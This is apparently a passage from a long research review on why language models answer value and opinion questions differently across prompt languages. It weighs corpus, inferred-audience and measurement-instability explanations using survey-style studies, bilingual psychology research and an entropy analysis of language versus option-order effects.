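Now suppose that the user adds a stated country, and that the model takes it at face value:

| Prompt (invented numbers) | Probability of an Indian audience | Probability of agreement |
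|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 95% | 0.78 |
| English | 10% | 0.44 |
| Hindi, "I am from India" | 100% | 0.80 |
| English, "I am from India" | 100% | 0.80 |
| Hindi, "I am from Canada" | 0% | 0.40 |
| English, "I am from Canada" | 0% | 0.40 |

Once the country is known, the language makes no further difference. Statisticians say that the audience *screens off* the language. The formula also predicts that "I am from India" should barely change the answer in Hindi, because the language has already given the model nearly the same information, but should change the English answer a lot. The corpus explanation predicts that a gap between the languages will remain when the country is the same, and a crossed design can test this.

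Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, use a similar equation to describe how an assistant should ideally adapt to its user. Their equation lets the answer depend on the whole conversation as well as on the user's background, so it is a general rule of probability that holds whatever the model does. The audience explanation could be false because it leaves the language out of the second factor.

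Real tests are harder to interpret than the example because a country describes an audience only roughly. Indians who write to a chatbot in Hindi may differ from those who write in English in region, schooling and income. If the model still answers the two groups differently after both have said "I am from India", the difference could reflect what it infers about these other traits.

Post-training could also tailor answers to an audience without the model inferring anything. If developers ask Hindi speakers to rate the Hindi replies, the model may learn to answer Hindi prompts the way those raters liked. The answers would suit a Hindi-speaking audience, but stating a country in the prompt would not remove the difference between answers in Hindi and answers in other languages.

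### What models infer about their users

Researchers call it *implicit personalization* when a model infers traits a user has not mentioned and adapts its replies to them. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) studied this in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each one, a simulated user said hello and then made six requests for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or being teased by friends. Some conversations contained only neutral items, such as bread, while others contained items that stereotypes link to one of 12 groups, such as miso soup for Asian users.

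To see what the models had inferred, the researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. They trained the probes on introductions in which users either stated their age, gender, race or social class or gave no such information. They applied the probes to conversations in which users had said nothing about themselves. The probe classified the user of Google's Gemma as Asian after 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of conversations full of stereotypically Asian items. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

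When asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Indirect requests sometimes revealed these inferences. When asked for a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Asking a chatbot where it thinks a user comes from is therefore a poor way to find out whether such a guess is affecting its answers.

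Neither the story nor the probe's output proves that the model had inferred who the user was, because a conversation about miso soup makes Asian topics more likely to come up next, whoever the user is. Changing the model's internal activations gives better evidence. When Neplenbroek and colleagues used the probe's weights to steer models towards the group the user had named, the models mentioned that group more often in their answers. Steering towards "no information" worked less well, and answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

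Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users said about themselves. In several kinds of conversation where the two conflicted, including those with users who introduced themselves as white, the probe assigned Gemma's user to the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and to the stated group 24% to 39% of the time. If a prompt's language works like these stereotypes, the sentence "I am from India" may not determine which audience the model infers. The prompt's language could then still affect the answer even if the audience explanation were correct.

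Language is itself a strong clue to nationality. Miao and colleagues translated 63 English conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese and asked Qwen where the user was from. It easily identified South Korea, France and Brazil, even when the prompt contained only the final question, leaving language as the only clue. Many people outside France and Brazil speak French and Portuguese, so the model was picking one likely country from several possible ones.

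The evidence above does not concern opinions, but a study by Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, comes closer. The researchers gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, four statements of a user's views on gun rights, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, which matched the views of either typical Republican or typical Democratic voters in the United States. ChatGPT received the statements either as custom instructions, which a user writes in the settings, or through its memory feature, which saves details from earlier chats. The researchers then started new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects.

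The answers varied with the politics ChatGPT could infer for each user. It used words such as "economy" and "local" more often for the Republican, and "democracy" and "global" more often for the Democrat. The answers for the Democrat with custom instructions and those for a user about whom ChatGPT had no information had the most similar vocabulary of any pair. So even an answer to an unknown user may suit some audiences better than others.

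This is evidence that an inferred audience can change answers that involve values, but it comes from a small qualitative study of one chatbot. The users had also stated their values explicitly and in some detail. The researchers had to discuss abortion with ChatGPT over eight prompts before it saved the Democrat's view to memory. It is also much easier to infer someone's likely views on the economy from their views on abortion and guns than to infer from their use of Hindi how close they think people should live to their parents.

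### How bilingual people answer questionnaires

Bilingual people also give different answers depending on the language of a questionnaire, and psychologists have long disagreed about why. Respondents may accommodate the questioner by giving the answer they think a speaker of that language would approve of. Or the language may act as a *prime*, a cue that brings one culture's norms and memories to mind without any thought of who is asking. The first possibility roughly parallels the accommodation version of the audience explanation, and the second roughly parallels the corpus explanation.

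Emilia Peytcheva, in a chapter of Sha and Gabel's *The Essential Role of Language in Survey Research* (2020), explains how the language of an interview could affect both the answers respondents form and how they edit them. Language can change how respondents understand a question, and it can make memories from the time when they used that language easier to recall. Before replying, respondents may also edit their answers to fit what the culture considers desirable. Peytcheva cites a 1965 study of Greek students at an American school in Greece, who answered the same attitude questions in Greek and English. Their answers in the two languages correlated only weakly on subjects where Greek and American ideas of a desirable answer differed, and strongly where the ideas agreed. Students would produce this pattern if they edited their answers for an American reader, but also if using English brought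 American norms to mind. Peytcheva describes the framework as "largely speculative" because existing survey data don't allow a direct test.

The largest experiments compare students from the same country who answer a questionnaire in different languages. Harzing (2004), in *Does Language Influence Response Styles?*, gave students in 14 countries a questionnaire either in English or in their own language, and used British students for comparison. Language made a significant difference in 25 of 51 comparisons on cultural values and 16 of 34 on the ideal job, but in only 5 of 21 on reasons for choosing a course. In 42 of these 46 cases, the answers in English were closer to those of the British students.

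The figure of 42 probably overstates the shift towards British answers. Harzing looked only at questions on which the native-language group differed significantly from the British. Some of those differences will have been partly due to chance, so a second group from the same country would tend to answer more like the British in any language. But chance doesn't explain why nearly half the comparisons on values showed a language effect. A follow-up in 24 countries, described in *Language effects in international mail surveys* (2018), also found a language effect. On all but 4 of 68 questions, countries differed more when students answered in their native languages than when they answered in English.

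Harzing calls the effect "cultural accommodation", but suggests that people unconsciously absorb a culture's attitudes as they learn its language, which is closer to priming than to pleasing a questioner. The results fit either explanation.

*Hablo Inglés y Español* describes an experiment that leaves the same doubt. Spanish-English bilinguals of Mexican descent rated themselves as more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious in English, matching the average difference between Americans and Mexicans. But an interviewer had spoken to them in the questionnaire's language just before they filled it in, so they may have been responding to the interviewer. *Political Implications of Bilingual Cognition* cites research finding that bilinguals' implicit attitudes towards ethnic groups were more or less favorable depending on the language of the test. Psychologists typically infer implicit attitudes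 from reaction times, which are hard to adjust for a questioner's benefit, so this result favors priming.

The effect doesn't always appear. *Is personality reflected in the gestures of second language speakers?* reports no significant differences between the answers that 39 people in Hong Kong gave to a personality questionnaire in Chinese and in English. A study with so few people could easily miss a small effect.

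The human studies make it plausible that language can change answers by suggesting who the audience is, but they can't show that this happens in a model. A bilingual person has memories of living in each culture and may care what an interviewer thinks, while a model is shaped only by text and whatever post-training has rewarded.

### From guessing the audience to answering for it

The formula multiplies two quantities, but most of the evidence from models concerns only one of them, how well they guess the audience. Miao and colleagues measured both the guess and its effect on the answer in the same conversations. They chose units of measurement and currencies because these have a correct answer for each country. A French user, for example, should get a temperature in Celsius and an American user should get it in Fahrenheit. Their simulated users, from ten countries, gave hints such as a name,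 the format of a phone number or a local shopping site, and then asked a question about a picture.

After one hint, the models identified the user's country about 80% of the time, and after two they were almost always right. Their choice of units was correct 30% to 60% of the time at the start and improved much more slowly, even though the prompt told them to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. Their answers could also be unrelated to their guesses. Without any hints, the larger Qwen model guessed that the user was American 94% of the time, yet the models mostly gave measurements in metric units.

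Qwen also failed to adapt consistently in the translated conversations, where language was a clue to the user's country. It could easily infer the country, but it still gave prices in US dollars 29% of the time when language was the only clue, and 5% of the time when the conversation also contained two hints. The gap between how often it could infer the country and how often it adapted its answer was much smaller than in English, but a price in won is clearly more useful to a Korean user. Inferring the audience is even weaker evidence that a model will change its answer to a moral question, where no answer is clearly more useful to a Korean user and developers may have trained the model to give everyone the same verdict.

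The models did have the knowledge they needed. When Miao and colleagues told them to work out the user's background before answering, the best ones chose the right unit about as often as they identified the right country. Reasoning without this instruction also helped, though less. Chatbots that reason before they reply may therefore adapt more to their audience than these results suggest. If the audience explanation is right, letting a model reason about the user should make its answers vary more with the language of the question.

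A change in the answer doesn't prove that the model is adapting to a particular culture, either. Miao and colleagues also showed Gemini pictures of clocks and asked whether the time was, for example, evening or night, which people in different countries may judge differently. A single cultural hint changed one answer from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. Gemini reacted to the hints, but in the same way for nearly every country. Researchers who looked only at the answers for the Indian user could easily have mistaken the change for an Indian view of when night begins.

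A model may be more likely to adapt its tone to the user than to adapt its verdicts. A warmer reply can please a user without contradicting anything the model would tell someone else, so post-training is less likely to suppress it. This fits both Anthropic's finding that Claude's replies differed in warmth and the stable verdicts in Piper's test.

The same ambiguity arises in disputes over inventions, where national loyalties are involved. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models in 12 languages who was behind 21 contested inventions and discoveries. Alexander Popov, whom Russia honors as the inventor of radio, appeared in 85% of the answers to Russian prompts but in only about half of the answers to prompts in other languages. Across all the disputes, the odds that a model named a claimant were 80% higher when the question was in the language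 associated with that person. Models named the most famous claimants, such as Bell and Newton, almost every time in any language.

A model that adapts to its audience would mention Popov to a Russian because a Russian would expect it. But Russian texts about radio also mention Popov more often, and Guey and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns in the training text may fully explain the effect.

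## The case that there are no stable values to shift

The corpus explanation and the audience explanation both need a model to have settled tendencies, either for each language or for each audience. According to the instability explanation it has none, and a translated question gets a different answer for much the same reason that a reworded one does. People who argue this way often run together three claims:

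- *Run-to-run variation*: the model gives different answers to exactly the same prompt.
- *Format effects*: its answers change with details that carry no meaning, such as the order of the answer options.
- *Context dependence*: its answers change so widely with the task or situation that nobody can ascribe a value to the model itself.

Averaging over enough runs removes run-to-run variation but not format effects, which researchers can find only by changing the format. Context dependence can be perfectly regular. It is a reason to doubt that a model has a single set of values, but not that language affects its answers.

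### Evidence for each claim

Some models' answers vary from run to run even at temperature zero, which should remove such variation. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) had models rank the same statements ten times. At temperature zero, the correlation between repeated rankings was 1.000 for Qwen3-32B but only 0.473 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Whether a prompt needs to be repeated a hundred times therefore depends on the model.

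A model can give the same answer on every run and still be sensitive to format. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) asked a small Qwen model pairs of yes-or-no questions. Its answers were almost certain for 17 of 18 pairs, yet several results depended on which label stood for "yes" and which for "no".

In *The Generation Gap*, Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) put 249 questions from the World Values Survey to models of the GPT-3.5 generation. They asked each question in eight versions, which differed in format details such as the question's number and the order of the prompt's parts. On 56.3% of the questions, the eight versions did not all produce the same answer.

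That result is less severe than it sounds, because a single dissenting version out of eight makes a question inconsistent. The models' answers varied mostly within a narrow range. On 68.1% of the questions, at least six versions agreed, and on 95.5%, more than half of the answers fell on one option or its immediate neighbors. Liu and colleagues also used a temperature of 1.0, so some of the disagreement may be run-to-run variation.

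The best evidence for context dependence comes from *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), which had five models choose between pairs of countries, for example by which has the more interesting culture. The models answered each question either on its own or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature.

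The models also chose between 50 outcomes, such as averting a death, receiving money or curing Alzheimer's disease. Their broad priorities were nearly the same in every task, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings, but their finer trade-offs differed. Trhlik and colleagues used the choices to calculate how much of one outcome a model would give up for another. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest of these exchange rates across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest.

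A model that writes a Reddit post may just be writing what Reddit users write, as a ghostwriter would. Trhlik and colleagues say that their experiments can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. If the guess is what changes, their result fits the audience explanation better than the instability explanation, and the prompt language would be another part of the context.

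### Three assumptions behind cultural surveys

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, make the fullest case that the cultural values researchers find in models are products of how they are measured. Using five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they tested three assumptions: that a model's cultural leanings hold when questions are asked differently (*stability*), that its leanings on a few issues predict its leanings on others (*extrapolability*), and that prompts can make it answer from a given culture's point of view (*steerability*).

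The stability test used 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered on a four-point scale. One comparison reversed the options, so that 1 stood for "not at all important" instead of "very important". Another asked for the full text of the chosen option instead of its number. Both changes significantly altered every model's answers.

Khan and colleagues converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1 to judge the size of these shifts. The format shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114. One step on a four-point scale is a third of the range, so a model shifts by about 0.114 on average if it moves one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions.

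A survey in a single format therefore can't reliably place a model closer to one country than to another. But the benchmark compares a single respondent with national averages, which differ little between countries because individual disagreements cancel out. One person's answers might also shift by more than 0.114 between two versions of a questionnaire.

The second stability test used a decision instead of a questionnaire. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs into pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, with 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The models then rated the letters, and the researchers varied four features of the task.

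| Change to the hiring task | Largest effect | Dimension with the largest effect | Dimensions with *p* < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for an explanation with the rating | 0.770 | Long-term vs. short-term orientation | 3 of 6 |
| Role: hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 0.367 | Long-term vs. short-term orientation | 3 of 6 |
| Comparing two letters or rating each separately | 0.168 | Indulgence vs. restraint | 3 of 6 |
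| Scale of 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.088 | Indulgence vs. restraint | 4 of 6 |

The effects in different rows are not strictly comparable, because Khan and colleagues used one measure for two-way comparisons and another for three-way ones. Still, the length of the scale, which was the least meaningful change, had the smallest maximum effect, and the two largest came from changes that could reasonably matter. Asking for an explanation may bring up considerations that a bare rating skips. The hiring manager prompt also described an organization "focused on improvement and progress", which is a reason to prefer a candidate who thinks long-term, and the other two role prompts had no such phrase. Much of the hiring evidence therefore bears on context dependence rather than format effects.

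Mazeika and colleagues had forced GPT-4o to choose between saving people from different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. In their last experiment on the form of the question, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and a person from another, for all pairs of 11 countries. It favored some countries on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "no preference" every time when a five-point scale offered that as the middle option.

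These two results are compatible. A person who considers all lives equal will still pick somebody if there is no other option, and a slight tendency may then decide every choice. A questionnaire that leaves out the neutral option can make such a tendency look like a firm ranking. If the tendency differs between Chinese and English, the questionnaire will appear to show a difference in values, even though the model would have chosen "no preference" in both languages.

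The other two assumptions also fared badly, though their tests provide less evidence about models. To test extrapolability, the researchers had the models answer a 24-question cultural survey as typical people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then by their scores on only some of them, and measured how well the groupings matched. With one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance. The same was true of the human data, so the test shows that a few dimensions are a poor guide to a culture, whether people or models answer the survey.

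To test steerability, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer the 180 questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. A prompt that software had optimized on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94. Models are evidently poor at imitating national opinion on request. But the comparison again uses an average of many people for each country, and a real individual's answers would also lie outside a tight cluster of national averages.

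Little of this evidence concerns random variation, despite the word "randomness" in the title. Except in the test about saving lives, the researchers set the temperature to zero and averaged three runs. They show that the form of a question can have large, repeatable effects. They did not vary the prompt language, and they say their work should not be taken to show that cultural surveys of models are fundamentally invalid.

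### How instability can look like national character

A model without cultural values could easily appear to have them. Suppose a model has no leaning on 40 yes-or-no questions and answers each one at random in both Chinese and English. A researcher asks every question five times in each language. For each question, the chance that the number of "yes" answers differs by three or more is 112/1,024, or 11%, so on average about four of the 40 questions will show a gap of at least 60 percentage points. More runs solve this problem, since with 100 runs per language such a gap almost never arises by chance.

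Repeated runs don't solve the problem of format. Suppose the model always gives the same answer to the same wording, but any rewording, in any language, has a 20% chance of changing the answer. If each of 40 questions is translated once, about eight answers will differ between Chinese and English. Because every repetition gives the same result, each of those eight differences will pass any significance test that relies on repeated runs.

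If wording alone is responsible, each of the eight changes is as likely to contradict the national stereotype as to match it. The chance that at least six of the eight match it is (28 + 8 + 1)/256, or about 14%. A researcher who compares English with ten other languages then has a 79% chance (1 − 0.855¹⁰) of finding at least one that fits its stereotype this well. This calculation assumes that the ten comparisons are independent, but they all use the same English wording, so one odd English sentence can make all ten languages seem to share a trait that English lacks.

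Random wording effects are most likely to look like a shift in values in studies with only a few questions per task, such as the one by Lu and colleagues. If wording shifts the answers to each of four questions in a random direction, all four will shift in the expected direction one time in sixteen.

Accidents of wording are a much worse explanation for a consistent lean across many questions, such as the more favorable answers about China that Waight and colleagues got from Chinese prompts. Unrelated accidents would almost never push so many answers in the same direction. The accidents may be partly related, because the same names and political terms recur in many of the questions, but a recurring term that always pushes answers in one direction is close to what the corpus explanation describes.

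If rewording an English question changes a model's answer as often as translating it does, there is no language effect to explain. Researchers have tested whether it does, using a survey in eight languages.

### Separating noise from signal

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) object in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* that Khan and colleagues treat instability as a single phenomenon. Nguyen and Ahmad divide the variation in a model's survey answers into parts and measure each one. Twelve models, from 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. The map places countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values.

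For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

(σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation. The first measures how much the answer varies over ten runs of one prompt. The second measures how much it varies over 30 versions of the system prompt, the background instruction that precedes the question, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average person" or "a typical individual". The third measures how much the average answers of the twelve models differ. When the ratio is above 1, the noise in one model's answer is larger than the typical difference between models.

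This happened in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. The median ratio was 0.87 and the highest was 5.56. Three other cases had no ratio, because Llama 3.1 8B always declined to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, declined one about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad treat refusal as a separate kind of failure, because otherwise a model that never answers would count as perfectly consistent.

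The results vary too much across models and questions to show that models in general are unstable. GPT-4o exceeded the threshold on six of ten questions, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so on only two, and Qwen2.5-3B on none. The median ratio was 0.00 for the questions that measure the importance of autonomy and 1.38 for the one on abortion. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the cultural map, comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by 0.11.

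A model can hold a position and still have a high ratio. The denominator is the spread between models, so if all twelve held the same view, even slight noise would push the ratio above 1. A low ratio doesn't guarantee stability either. The question on homosexuality had a median ratio of only 0.57, partly because several models always gave the highest rating, 10. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. The standard deviation of its answers was 1.23 on the ten-point scale, so many of these changes were probably a point or two.

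Some of what Nguyen and Ahmad count as prompt noise is also arguably context, since people too may answer a combative interviewer differently. Their method would work well for studying language effects, if the spread in answers between languages were treated as the signal, but they asked all their questions in English.

The results do contradict the strongest version of the instability explanation. All ten models that answered every question fell in the self-expression half of the map under the neutral prompt, so a model's general region is reliable even though its exact position isn't.

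In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion on a much larger scale. They sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The models' answers fluctuated around a fairly stable center. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the population of any country. Most models were also further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other. This evidence suggests that models do have a characteristic set of values, which doesn't match the culture of any country.

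Their evidence on random variation is weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to over half of the queries in a subjective task, but the task was to predict the emoji in a tweet. A model could answer inconsistently on that task and still answer questions about equality consistently.

### From multiple choice to advice

People usually ask chatbots for practical advice, such as what to do about a sister or a job, and few ask for a rating of the importance of God from 1 to 10. Advice given in free text also can't be affected by the order of answer options, because there are none. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) supports this distinction between survey ratings and practical advice. When five models reworded the instructions, the tested models' self-reported values changed moderately, while their decisions in tasks that required applying a value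 hardly changed.

Other findings conflict. *GYROval* (2026) describes three studies. In one, models' survey answers came close to random after the researchers corrected for option order and labels. In another, cultural differences grew stronger without fixed options. In the third, models were fairly consistent across multiple choice and free text. So removing the options may remove noise or reveal differences that the options had hidden.

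One experiment suggests that inconsistency between languages has similar causes in multiple-choice and free-text answers. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) describes a way of training models to give the same answer to a cultural question in eight languages. The relative improvement was about the same in both formats. If option order had caused most of the inconsistency, the inconsistency should have been largely limited to multiple choice. But the free-text answers were short phrases, such as an athlete's name, not advice.

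Advice also includes reasons, and giving reasons can change the verdict. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), three models stated whether they would support affordable housing. When they had to give reasons first, their choices matched their direct answers only 79.4%, 70.3% and 64.7% of the time. A multiple-choice answer is an uncertain guide to what the model will recommend in a full reply. It may be an even worse guide to how firmly the model will recommend it, since most of the verdicts in Piper's test were the same in six languages.

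### How stable are people?

Human answers move too. Kang cites a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of Americans called Bill Clinton honest if the question came first, and 57% if they had just answered the same question about Al Gore. Gore's rating was 68% in first place and 60% in second. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives further examples from the United States:

- In 2008, 88% of respondents were dissatisfied with the state of the country if they had just rated President Bush, compared with 78% otherwise.
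- In 2005, 51% favored letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44% favored letting them assist such patients "in committing suicide".
- After the 2008 election, 58% chose the economy from a list as their most important issue, while 35% named it without a list.

Nobody concludes from this that Americans had no opinion of Clinton or the economy. But the effects in humans tend to have understandable causes. The word "suicide" has connotations, and thinking about Bush reminds people of what they dislike. Meaningless changes, such as reordering the options, usually matter less. Pew Research Center (2019) found that the order of the options in "select all that apply" questions shifted answers by an average of 3 percentage points across 21 surveys, although one shift reached 15 points.

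Models seem to react differently from people to changes in how a question is asked. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine models for five well-known human biases. No model showed the human pattern on all five, and every model reacted significantly to changes that don't affect people. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than is usual in human surveys.

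Newer models may be steadier. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had GPT-6-sol answer a policy survey in the role of many different citizens. Its answers differed from the real population's by an average of 31 percentage points with the options in their original order and 33 points with them in random order. The order made little difference to this average gap, but changes on individual questions could have canceled out. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that a model's earlier answers still influence its later ones. The size of this effect depends on the model, the release and the system prompt, so a correction that works for one release may fail for the next.

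How stable an answer must be depends on the claim. Researchers can say that a model opposes putting sons' education first if its answers stay on the same side when the wording changes. They can say that it is more collectivist in Chinese than in English only if the difference between the languages is larger than the differences between wordings within each language. Many models stay on the same side on many questions, but few studies of language have compared differences between languages with differences between wordings.

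Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a stricter standard. If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should still prefer that outcome after it is improved. They wrote a series of seven versions, from least to most desirable, for each of 100 outcomes and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. On average, only 59.5% of the series were free of reversals, in which a better version won less often than a worse one. When comparing the versions directly, the models ordered them correctly 97.3% of the time, so the reversals did not come from misunderstanding which version was better.

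One changed choice in twenty is enough to produce a reversal, so the test is demanding and people might fail it too. The general trend was still strong, and the version's desirability helped predict the model's choices for about 95% of the outcomes. Reasoning before choosing raised GPT-5.4's score from 41.3% to 58.6%, while larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

The scores also depended on the subject. When the models reasoned first, 89% of the series about saving lives and species were free of reversals, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the training text contains the most disagreement about those last two subjects. Cultures also differ on them, so surveys of a model's cultural values tend to cover the subjects on which its choices are least orderly.

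## Is the effect of language larger than the effect of wording and format?

According to the instability explanation, answers differ between languages only because translation changes the text of the prompt. If so, knowing a prompt's language should help predict the answer no more than knowing a trivial detail such as the order of the options. The corpus and audience explanations both predict that language matters more than that. The format experiments by Khan and colleagues can't distinguish between these predictions because they used only one language.

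Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, gave six open models a 24-question survey in English and Chinese, and reported that a model's values are fairly consistent within one language but differ between the two. However, the prompts they compared within a language differed in the nationality, age and gender of a simulated respondent, not in the wording of the questions. Shuffling the answer options did change the answers. On a scale based on differences between human nations, switching to Chinese changed the answers more than shuffling did for four of the six models, and less for the other two.

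*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) used about 8,000 questions in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and found large models relatively consistent across both paraphrases and translations. On paraphrases, the models were at least as consistent as human participants. The researchers had no human benchmark for translations because they had trouble finding people who spoke several of the languages.

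### Eight languages and 5,760 prompts

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, compared language with format much more thoroughly. They took 24 questions from the European Values Study, a survey that human translators had already put into many languages. Each question had five answer options, and for each one the researchers built every combination of:

- eight languages (Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish)
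- the 120 possible orders of the five options
- letters or numbers as option labels
- three endings for the prompt (nothing, a space or a new line after the final colon)

This makes 5,760 prompts per question. Labat and colleagues recorded the option label to which the model gave the highest probability, rather than sampling answers, so repeated runs of the same prompt always gave the same answer. Every language appeared with every order, label and ending, so a general preference for the first option, for example, would affect all eight languages alike.

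To screen for consistency, the researchers tried ten of the questions on 32 open models. They ran the full set only on the seven that gave their most common answer to more than 40% of the prompts, twice the rate of random guessing. Even the most consistent model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave its most common answer only 59% of the time, or 77% after the researchers merged the five options into agree, neutral and disagree. Because this filter counted disagreement between languages as inconsistency, it may have excluded models that answered consistently within each language but differently across them.

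### Entropy and mutual information

Labat and colleagues measured the spread of a model's answers by their *entropy*:

H(R) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r)

Here p(r) is the share of prompts that produce answer r, and the sum covers all possible answers. Entropy is 0 bits if the model always gives the same answer, 1 bit if it gives two answers equally often, and 1.585 bits if it gives three equally often.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which entropy falls, on average, once the language L is known:

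I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L)

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question equally often in two languages, and answers yes with a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. Overall, it answers yes half the time, so the entropy is 1 bit. Within either language, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because the answer is usually the same. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.53 bits. If the model were equally likely to answer yes in both languages, knowing the language would not reduce the entropy, so the mutual information would be zero, however much the answers varied.

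The same calculation works for option order or any other feature of the prompt. These are the averages over the 24 questions, with three merged answers:

| Model (all post-trained) | Language, bits | Option order, bits | Language, normalized | Option order, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.187 | 0.211 | 0.082 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.276 | 0.238 | 0.120 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.199 | 0.227 | 0.083 | 0.052 |
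| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.238 | 0.258 | 0.098 | 0.059 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.353 | 0.260 | 0.146 | 0.060 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.214 | 0.209 | 0.088 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.258 | 0.261 | 0.104 | 0.059 |

Language carries between 0.187 and 0.353 bits of information. In the two-language example, the lower value would correspond to agreement rates of about 75% in one language and 25% in the other, and the higher value to about 83% and 17%. Option order carries a similar amount of information, and slightly more than language in four of the seven models. Language ranks first in every model only after normalization, and Labat and colleagues base their conclusion that it is the most informative of the four features on the normalized values.

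The normalized figures are the mutual information divided by the average of the answers' entropy and the feature's entropy. Eight equally common languages have an entropy of 3 bits, while 120 equally common orders have 6.9 bits, so the division shrinks the figure for order much more. Correcting for the number of orders is reasonable, because each order appears in only 48 prompts per question and some will seem to favor an answer by luck. But by a standard approximation, luck would add only about 0.03 bits to the figure for order. Subtracting that amount puts language clearly ahead in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, and level or slightly ahead in the other five models. The normalized figures therefore exaggerate language's lead.

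Language matters about as much as option order, which is roughly what the instability explanation predicts. But scrambling a five-point scale is a fairly drastic change, because most of the 120 orders would look strange to a person, for instance with "disagree" between "agree strongly" and "agree". Language carries at least five times as much information as the option labels or the ending of the prompt, which are much more trivial.

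In all 25 models that failed the filter, order carried more information than language. In the version of Llama-3.1-70B without post-training, order carried 0.930 bits and language carried 0.015. That model had learned only from pretraining text, but a model that chooses options mainly by their position can't express an attitude in any language. Its answers are therefore not evidence about what it learned from the text, and they don't refute the corpus explanation.

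### Which answers split by language

The averages hide large differences between questions. Language carried the most information about answers to four statements on work and family:

- "To fully develop your talents, you need to have a job" (0.56 bits on average across the seven models)
- caring for a seriously ill parent is mainly the adult child's duty (0.43)
- work should always come first, even if it means less spare time (0.39)
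- having children is a duty to society (0.38)

Answers on gender equality hardly varied. For all seven models, the most common answer in every language was to disagree that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. In 55 of the 56 combinations of model and language, the most common answer was to agree that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. The count was the same for agreeing to give part of one's income to prevent pollution.

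Some unstable answers depend little on language. Responses to the statement that claims about environmental threats are exaggerated had the same entropy as responses to the statement that work should come first, 1.34 bits. But language accounted for only 0.20 bits of the variation on environmental threats, half as much as on work, so most of that variation is well described as instability.

Labat and colleagues suggest that post-training produced the answers that are uniform across languages. Developers train models to be "harmless", and their guidelines often cover discrimination and damage to the environment. A model trained to reject sexist hiring may reject it in every language. Developers have less reason to train a model on whether people have a duty to society to have children, so differences between languages learned in pretraining could remain on that question. Labat and colleagues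 also mention the more general possibility that training has made the model's answers only partly consistent across languages.

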